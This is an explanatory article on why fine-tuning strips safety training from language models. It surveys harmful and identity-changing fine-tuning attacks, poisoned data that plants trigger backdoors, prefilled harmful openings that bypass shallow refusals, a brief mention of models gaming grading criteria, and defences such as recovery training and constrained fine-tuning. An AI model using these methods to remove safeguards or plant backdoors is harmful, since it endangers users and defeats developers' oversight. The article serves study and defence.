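# Why safety training is easily undone by later fine-tuning

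## What a few fine-tuning steps do to a safety-trained model

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. It comes near the end of training, when the model already has nearly all of its knowledge and skill. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their own, and a short run can remove most of the model's refusals. An attacker can do this on purpose with a handful of examples. Fine-tuning also weakens refusals, to a lesser degree, when developers only want a better chatbot for their business and their data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have documented the effect since 2023 and hardly anyone disputes it, but they disagree about the cause. The cause bears on whether better safety training could fix the problem or whether the fix has to come from somewhere else.

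### From raw text to refusal

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and each adjustment raises the probability of the token that came next. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, and it has no settled habit of refusing anything. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. In preference training, it gets two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative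 to the worse. Some developers do this directly, while others first train a second model to score answers and then train the main model to score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model mostly learns to refuse during these stages, from conversations in which the assistant declines a harmful request or from pairs in which the refusal is the better answer.

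These last stages use relatively little data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute publishes the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that prepare the model for long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers come after that. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's total post-training data at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining figure. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens against 8 trillion, or about half a percent.

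The gap in computing time is similar. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on the model of that name, gives roughly 235,000 GPU hours for pretraining and 4,000 for post-training. The gap in calendar time is smaller. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 47 days up to the end of pretraining and about 9 days after it, but Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. All of these figures cover the whole of post-training, which also has to teach conversation, mathematics, code and instruction following, so only part of that already small amount of time goes to refusal.

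### What a gradient step does

A later user who fine-tunes a model usually does what the developer did in supervised fine-tuning, only with fewer examples. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, the training program computes a loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. If that probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If it is 0.5, the loss is 0.7. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list with one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up. A gradient step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

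$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step and is typically tiny, such as 0.00005. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so a dataset of ten examples with a batch size of ten gives one step per epoch.

This formula has no term for safety. If the dataset consists of mathematics problems, training does not correct the weights if the model stops refusing to help with fraud. The model uses the same weights for every task, so a step that improves its mathematics also changes, by some amount, how it answers every other prompt.

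To measure how much a model's answers have changed, researchers often use the KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. Take each possible token, compute the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability and the second's, and average these logarithms, weighting each token by the first model's probability. Suppose that after some harmful request a safety-trained model begins with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the two are equally likely. The KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one is then

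$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37.$$

If fine-tuning had only shifted the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, the figure would be 0.002. For two identical models, it is zero. The order of the models matters, since putting the fine-tuned model first changes the original figure from 0.37 to 0.51.

### Scoring refusal

Refusal itself gets a cruder measure, the attack success rate or ASR: the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Lower is safer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

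$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\big].$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful test prompts and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's reply to prompt $x$. The bold 1 equals one if the judge, usually another language model, labels the reply unsafe, and zero otherwise. If 33 of 330 replies are unsafe, the ASR is 10%.

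ASRs are hard to compare across papers because research groups use different prompts, judges and thresholds for "unsafe". Two models with an ASR of 30% in different papers may not be equally dangerous. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning within one paper is more reliable.

### Ten examples and five steps

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models, both now outdated, that had been through extensive safety training. They could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through the company's paid service, which let them control only the data and the number of epochs. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat was an open model with 7 billion weights, and they trained all of them.

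They wrote 330 harmful prompts for the test, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies graded 5, the most harmful. This is an ASR with a strict threshold, since a reply graded 4 does not count. They tested the models before and after fine-tuning on three kinds of data.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
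|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 10 examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Explicitly harmful | 100 examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Identity-changing | 10 examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Benign (Alpaca) | full dataset, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Benign (Dolly) | full dataset, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Benign with images (LLaVA-Instruct) | full dataset, 1 epoch | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

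The explicitly harmful data paired harmful requests with replies that complied. None of these requests appeared in the test, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising a few bad answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 US cents. On Llama-2, ten examples in a single batch, repeated for five epochs, raised the harmfulness rate from almost zero to one half in five gradient steps. Qi and colleagues estimate that the models' safety tuning used thousands or millions of examples.

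The identity-changing data consisted of ten hand-written conversations that gave the model a new identity and contained no harmful content. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged any of them. After three epochs of training on these conversations, Llama-2 already gave harmful answers to 54.2% of the test prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 7.3%. The original models had refused every test prompt when given the same accompanying instructions, so the training must have caused the change.

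The benign rows make the problem more than a matter of security. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. The damage was much smaller than in the attacks, but it appeared in every case they tried. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse, while more epochs did not reliably do so. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, or there might be a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, so that training for one weakens the other.

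Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data reduced the harm, but no mixture brought a model back to its original harmfulness rate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 of these safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the ten identity-changing examples lowered it from 87.3% to 13.0%. The effect was smaller with the Alpaca dataset, where 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% and 1,000 did no better.

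The researchers inferred from the five gradient steps that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". This is a natural inference, but the experiment does not establish it. The experiment shows that a few steps can move the model from refusing to complying, but not what changes in the model along the way, whether the old behaviour is gone or only overridden, or whether the same few steps would have changed some other behaviour just as fast.

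Later models have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from near 0% to up to 85.7%. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from Dolly and used a separate model to rate the safety of its replies throughout. The safety score fell only from about 5 to about 4 early on, while the weights were changing quickly, and then dropped below 1 as the weights changed more slowly. A model can therefore seem almost as safe as before partway through fine-tuning and yet be close to failure, at least in this one run.

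### Poisoned examples

The datasets discussed so far have been either entirely benign or made up entirely of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. In practice the two can be mixed. An attacker can slip a small number of damaging examples, called poisoned examples, into a large and otherwise ordinary dataset, and the developer then trains on it without knowing they are there. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to contribute to the data, for instance as a contractor or through a public web page.

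Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the proportion of bad examples in the training data hardly matters, so a hundred of them would do about as much harm among 100,000 good examples as among 1,000. Their attacks plant a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

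In their largest experiment, they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to implant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text, as is usual. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

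Gibberish is a nuisance and not a loss of refusal, so the fine-tuning experiments bear more closely on safety training. There the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger was present. ASR in this setting means compliance with the trigger in place. They varied the clean data over two orders of magnitude, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again decided the outcome. A curve that they fitted to the results makes the point well. For $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$,

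$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

With $k = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives 61%. Raising $n$ to 100,000 lowers the result only to 49%, and then doubling the poisoned examples to 40 raises it to 84%. The equation's exact form deserves little weight, since Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data or in the permitted operations yield different equations. But experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo found a similar pattern. A backdoor that made the model switch from English to German passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

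This result is about planting an exception to refusal. The poisoned models still refused when the trigger was absent, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. Each dataset also contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The experiments therefore don't show whether a fixed number of harmful examples, with no trigger and no refusals beside them, would weaken refusal in general regardless of the size of the dataset.

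The backdoors were themselves fragile. When all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning and clean data followed, their success rate eventually fell to nearly zero. In the language-switching case, 100 corrective examples were enough to bring the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. So a behaviour recently added by fine-tuning can be as easy to remove as refusal is, which is weak evidence against any explanation that treats the fragility as unique to safety. This isn't a general rule, since Souly and colleagues point to earlier work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors in larger models survived standard safety training.

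Clean data can even help a poison rather than dilute it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. Earlier work had shown that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, provided both start from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts from a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

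Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not the reason. When the dataset size was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and it was absent when none or all of them were poisoned.

The proposed explanation is about credit. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with the trait, and it attributes the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Nobody asks for number lists in ordinary conversation, so the trait never shows. The clean lists present the same task without the trait. That leaves the name as the only remaining candidate, and names do come up in conversation. A simple regression model puts this into a formula for the fraction $L$ of the trait that gets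 through:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how firmly training holds the model to its old behaviour on the task and on the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03 regardless of the amount, which is consistent with the German experiment, where general instruction data had no effect. The formula can't account for the cases in which a large enough amount of poisoned data worked without any clean data.

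The finding fits the experiments on trigger phrases better than it first seems to. In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned examples showed the bad behaviour openly, and the data always included refusals of similar requests without the trigger. This gave the data, from the start, the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, which may be why further clean data made so little difference.

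These results bear only indirectly on safety training, because none of the traits studied was a loss of refusal. The closest experiment used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under a special instruction that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the examples in the dataset, the rate was 15.7%. The effect is modest, the model is small, and most of the work used a fine-tuning method that trains only small added matrices. Still, the result undermines the auditing practice of training on a suspicious part of a dataset separately and calling it harmless if the model's behavior doesn't change.

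Misaligned answers of this sort differ from lost refusals. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on many unrelated questions (described by Betley and colleagues, 2025, and summarised in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). A model that has lost its refusals, by contrast, may behave well until someone asks it for something harmful.

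### How far to trust a single score

Most of the results above come from one or a few training runs, and the paper by Fraser and colleagues is mainly about how much such results vary. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Alpaca and on Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, using a separate model to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request.

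Changing only the seed could change the score considerably. The largest gap was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. The same fine-tuned model also scored differently on repeated tests when its replies involved some random sampling, and these scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one example, the model scolded the user for a hateful request once and fulfilled it another time.

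A nine-point gap between two methods, each tested with a single run, may be due to chance, and much of the literature on defences rests on gaps of about that size. Noise can't plausibly explain the central results of 2023, where a model went from 0.3% to 80%, but it could explain smaller differences. Llama-2 scored 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly, but with 330 prompts, a rate near 12% has a margin of about 3.5 points either way from the choice of prompts alone. Variation between seeds adds further uncertainty, so these two results are not enough to conclude that Dolly is the safer dataset. Shared test suites such as TamperBench can remove differences in set-up between papers, but not variation between seeds.

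Another problem with this study is that Fraser and colleagues describe their two models as instruction-tuned but link to the plain pretrained versions. If they used those versions, there was little safety training to lose, and part of the rise in fulfilled requests may only reflect that the models learned to answer instructions at all. The evidence on variation between seeds would still hold, but their most interesting side result becomes harder to interpret. When Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions instead of the answers in the two datasets, the harmfulness score rose far less. Fraser and colleagues take this to mean that new content causes the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. It could equally mean that a pretrained model learns little about following instructions from its own attempts.

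When the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025, its harmfulness score went down. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added its own safeguards. A score from a commercial service therefore measures the company's precautions as well as the model, which is one reason most research on why fine-tuning undoes safety training uses open models.

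### Five explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why a few fine-tuning steps can undo safety training. The first is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past them without refusing will go on to comply. The second is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, where even a small change has a large effect on the output. The third, called elasticity, is that a model trained further tends to drift back towards its pretraining data because there is so much more of it than safety data. The fourth is that what a model learns early lasts longer, and refusal is learned last. The fifth is that the fine-tuning recipe is at fault, especially learning rates and other settings that move the weights further than the new task requires.

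## The view that safety training changes mainly the first words of an answer

The first of the five explanations is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a different opening can lead to a completely different answer. If safety training works mainly by making the model open with "I cannot", it may have changed little about what the model would write after some other opening. In that case, changing the opening undoes most of the training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) remains the strongest case for this view. It uses the term "shallow alignment" for safety training that changes the pretrained model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. The paper reuses the 330 test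 prompts and strict grading from the 2023 experiments with ten and a hundred harmful examples, which Xiangyu Qi also led.

### Giving a pretrained model a refusal to continue

Safety-trained models open their refusals in nearly the same way every time. On the 330 harmful prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To test how much these words matter, Qi and colleagues took the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, wrote the first words of each answer, and let the models continue.

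With no set opening, the pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts and the pretrained Gemma to 85.4%. When the answers had to begin with "I apologize", the rates fell to 14.4% and 14.1%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to the rates for the safety-trained versions with no set opening (0% and 2.1%).

Pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just declined, so the model learns this pattern before safety training begins. Safety training could therefore produce refusals just by raising the probability of a few opening tokens, since the model would already tend to continue them as a refusal. The experiment shows that this would work, but it can't show whether safety training actually works this way.

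### The per-token KL profile

To find out, the researchers compared safety-trained and pretrained models one token at a time. They paired each of the 330 prompts with a harmful answer, which they obtained from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For each position $k$ in the answer, they gave both models the prompt $x$ and the tokens before that position, $y_{<k}$, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

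$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here "aligned" is the safety-trained model and "base" is the pretrained one. A model that had learned to avoid harm throughout an answer should differ from its pretrained version at every token position, because it could stop a harmful answer at any point. In both the Llama and Gemma models, $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

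The pattern also appears in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer, falling to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. The lower figure is still larger than the 0.37 in the previous section's worked example, where a model's chance of opening with "I" fell from 0.9 to 0.5. Safety training evidently does change later tokens, though much less than the first ones.

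A model can therefore refuse reliably and still continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they supplied 40, compared with close to zero when they supplied none. The rate stayed well below 100%, which might mean that some of the safety training affects later parts of the answer, or only that the strict grading does not count milder failures.

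A weakness of the KL evidence is that the pattern isn't specific to safety. Qi and colleagues point to earlier work by Lin and others, who found that the difference between pretrained models and assistants also shrinks over the course of an answer to an ordinary request. Post-training in general seems to mostly change the start of an answer. If so, shallowness alone does not explain why refusal would be more fragile than the other habits a model picks up in post-training.

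### What harmful fine-tuning changes

The next experiment repeated the 2023 attack with 100 harmful examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in batches of 64 and with a learning rate of 0.00002. The ASR was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This time the researchers also recorded what happened at each token position. The loss for an answer is a sum with one term per token,

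$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so it is possible to see which tokens contribute most to it. At the beginning of fine-tuning, the terms for the first few tokens were far larger than the rest, and so were their gradients. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model's probabilities had also moved furthest from those of the original at these early positions.

Tokens with a larger loss also produce a larger gradient. A model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to its own score is $p - 1$. This is $-0.999$ for a token with probability 0.001 and $-0.01$ for one with probability 0.99, so the gradient on the less likely token's score is about a hundred times larger. A safety-trained model gives the first word of a harmful answer a very low probability,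 but the rest is fairly predictable once that word is there. The first fine-tuning updates therefore act mostly on the tokens whose probabilities safety training changed most.

This would explain why five or six steps can be enough, because little has to change. But the evidence is only a correlation: the opening tokens change most as safety disappears, and some other, smaller change could still be the cause. Settling this requires an intervention, and one of the paper's two remedies also serves as one.

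### Why training would settle for the opening

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, give three reasons why safety training would mainly change the first words of an answer. People tend to state a refusal at the start, so the refusals in the training data open alike. Many kinds of preference training also include a KL penalty, which discourages wider change by penalizing differences from the model as it was before. And because early tokens steer later ones, changing the opening achieves most of what changing the whole answer would. The resulting refusals are very uniform. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, every refusal started with the token "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill". They use this regularity to restore refusals with a fixed opening, which is relevant to whether fine-tuning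 erases refusal at all.

Qi and colleagues add that the data lack answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse, because no human annotator would naturally write one. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal to such requests, what it would write after starting to comply hardly affects its score.

The arithmetic is easy to follow. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is that of its first token times that of the rest given the first:

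$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 probability of finishing one it has started, so the probability of a complete harmful answer is 0.45. If safety training lowers the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of a complete harmful answer falls to 0.00009. The model now looks extremely safe, but it still has a 0.9 probability of finishing a harmful answer once it has started one.

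Three more recent papers try to derive this from the gradient. In the most general of them, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1 and assumes that training minimises the expected score plus a KL penalty. Let $h_t$ now stand for the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways in which the model might continue. Then

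$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there affects the expected harm. Suppose a model can open with "I" or "Sure", and the expected harm is 0.02 after "I" and 0.9 after "Sure". Training then has a strong signal at the first position. If the expected harm stays at 0.9 whatever word follows "Sure", the covariance at the second position is zero, and training has no signal there. Young calls the last position at which the choice still matters the harm horizon, and concludes that under the usual objective, neither more data nor better optimisation would make safety reach beyond it.

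The theorem is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the opening determines the harm. Expected harm is averaged over the model's own continuations, so if the model sometimes recovered after "Sure", the next few words would again affect it and the training signal would return there. On this account, shallow safety perpetuates itself because the model never recovers, so training never rewards recovery. Young also points out a complication in reading the KL profile. All positions share the same weights, so changing the opening also changes the probabilities of later tokens in ways unrelated to harm. A high KL divergence late in an answer is therefore poor evidence of deep safety. How often the model returns to a refusal from a partly harmful answer would be a better measure.

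*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained on written refusals or on pairs of answers. It assumes that once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already gives each next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ this bound is about $0.14C$, so training on the later tokens of a refusal changes the model little.

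The measured probabilities are less extreme than the theorem assumes. When Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the first positions, but to values around 0.5, which they argue are high for ordinary language. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound equals $C$ and rules out nothing. They say their measurements support a softer version of the assumption. The direction of the effect seems right, but the theorem overstates its strength.

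Bach and colleagues offer a looser account, in which the training signal weakens over the course of an answer because later tokens depend on longer chains of context. If that reasoning were right, pretraining should also teach models little about the later parts of a document, but Lyu and colleagues found that pretrained models predict later tokens better than early ones.

All three accounts address why safety training would be shallow, but none shows that shallow training is easier to undo. The two remedies are more informative on that question.

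### Training on answers that begin badly

In the first remedy, Qi and colleagues train the model to recover. Each example combines a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Ordinary safety training raises the probability of $r$ given $x$. Recovery training raises the probability of $r$ given $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$, so the target text starts to comply and then abruptly refuses. The training minimises

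$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The second term pairs ordinary requests $x'$ from Alpaca with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its other behaviour. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful prompts. The value of $k$ was zero half of the time, which made the example a normal refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100.

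They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat because they could not repeat Meta's safety training from the beginning. The KL divergence from the pretrained model rose at later positions, as intended. With five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The ASR also fell for two other attacks that do not change the weights. It fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that optimises a string of text added to the prompt, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for one that tries many sampling settings. The model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

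Young gives this kind of training a theoretical basis by adding a penalty for failing to recover. Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to the penalty is to add a fixed amount to the log-odds of breaking off. Suppose the pretrained model has a 1% chance of breaking off, which is a log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 3 raises the probability to 17%. The same addition raises a probability of 0.01% to only 0.2%. A much larger penalty is therefore needed for recovery from deep inside a harmful answer, where the pretrained model would almost never stop. Young also doubts that a model of limited size can learn to recover from every possible bad start.

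To test whether the recovery-trained model's safety lasts through further fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues ran the same six fine-tuning jobs on it and on the original model. Three of the jobs used Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise; SQL Create Context, a set of database query tasks; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, original model | ASR, recovery-trained model |
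|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Recovery training removed most of the damage from benign fine-tuning and much less of the damage from the attacks. Bach and colleagues confirmed the benign half in a separate test. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the model gave harmful answers in 21.4% of cases. If it had gone through recovery training first, the figure was 4.4%. (They label the measure a rejection rate, but lower is safer.)

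Their own remedy penalises tokens that the pretrained model favours more than the safety-trained model does in harmful contexts. It reached the same 4.4% on Llama-2 but did less well on newer models. With the same fine-tuning, it lowered the rate from 25.3% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 13.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Deepening safety training seems to help against benign fine-tuning generally, but other models may not get the near-complete protection seen in Llama-2.

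Some of the gain may come from the amount of additional safety training rather than its depth. Half of the recovery examples were ordinary refusals, and the comparison in the table is with a model that had no additional safety training.

### Holding the first tokens in place

The second remedy changes the later fine-tuning instead of the safety training. Its loss keeps the early tokens of each answer close to the safety-trained model and leaves the rest nearly free:

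$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1. Its argument contains the logarithm of a ratio, the target token's current probability divided by its probability in the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. As this ratio grows, $\sigma$ approaches 1 and $\log \sigma$ approaches zero, so raising the token's probability further gains little. The strength parameter $\beta_t$ sets how soon this happens at position $t$.

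The effect is clearest in the gradient, which equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for that token times a weight. If $r_t$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the weight simplifies to

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the two models are identical, so $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, and training proceeds as usual. Suppose the safety-trained model gave the target token "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and fine-tuning has so far raised it to 0.1, so the ratio is 100. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2/(1 + 1.58) = 0.77$, and training keeps raising the token's probability at about three quarters of the usual strength. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, the weight is $2/(1 + 10) = 0.18$. With $\beta_t = 2$, it is $2/(1 + 10{,}000) = 0.0002$, and the probability barely changes. If a target token has become less probable than it was under the safety-trained model, the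 ratio is below 1 and the weight is between 1 and 2, so training raises the token's probability more strongly than usual.

Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. They also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate to its full value over the first ten steps. The constraint has no effect at the first step, when every weight is 1, so a full-sized step then could do damage before the constraint begins to act. They tested each component separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All figures in the table are percentages. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K and overlap with a reference answer for the other two.

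| Fine-tuning data and measure | Before | Standard | Constrained | Standard, warm-up | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 1.5 | 88.9 | 29.1 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| Identity-changing, ASR | 0 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 44.8 | 8.1 |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 1.7 | 90.9 | 9.7 | 80.5 | 10.9 |
| Samsum, ASR | 1.5 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context, ASR | 1.5 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
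| GSM8K, ASR | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Samsum, task score | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context, task score | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K, task score | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.2 | 41.6 | 37.4 |

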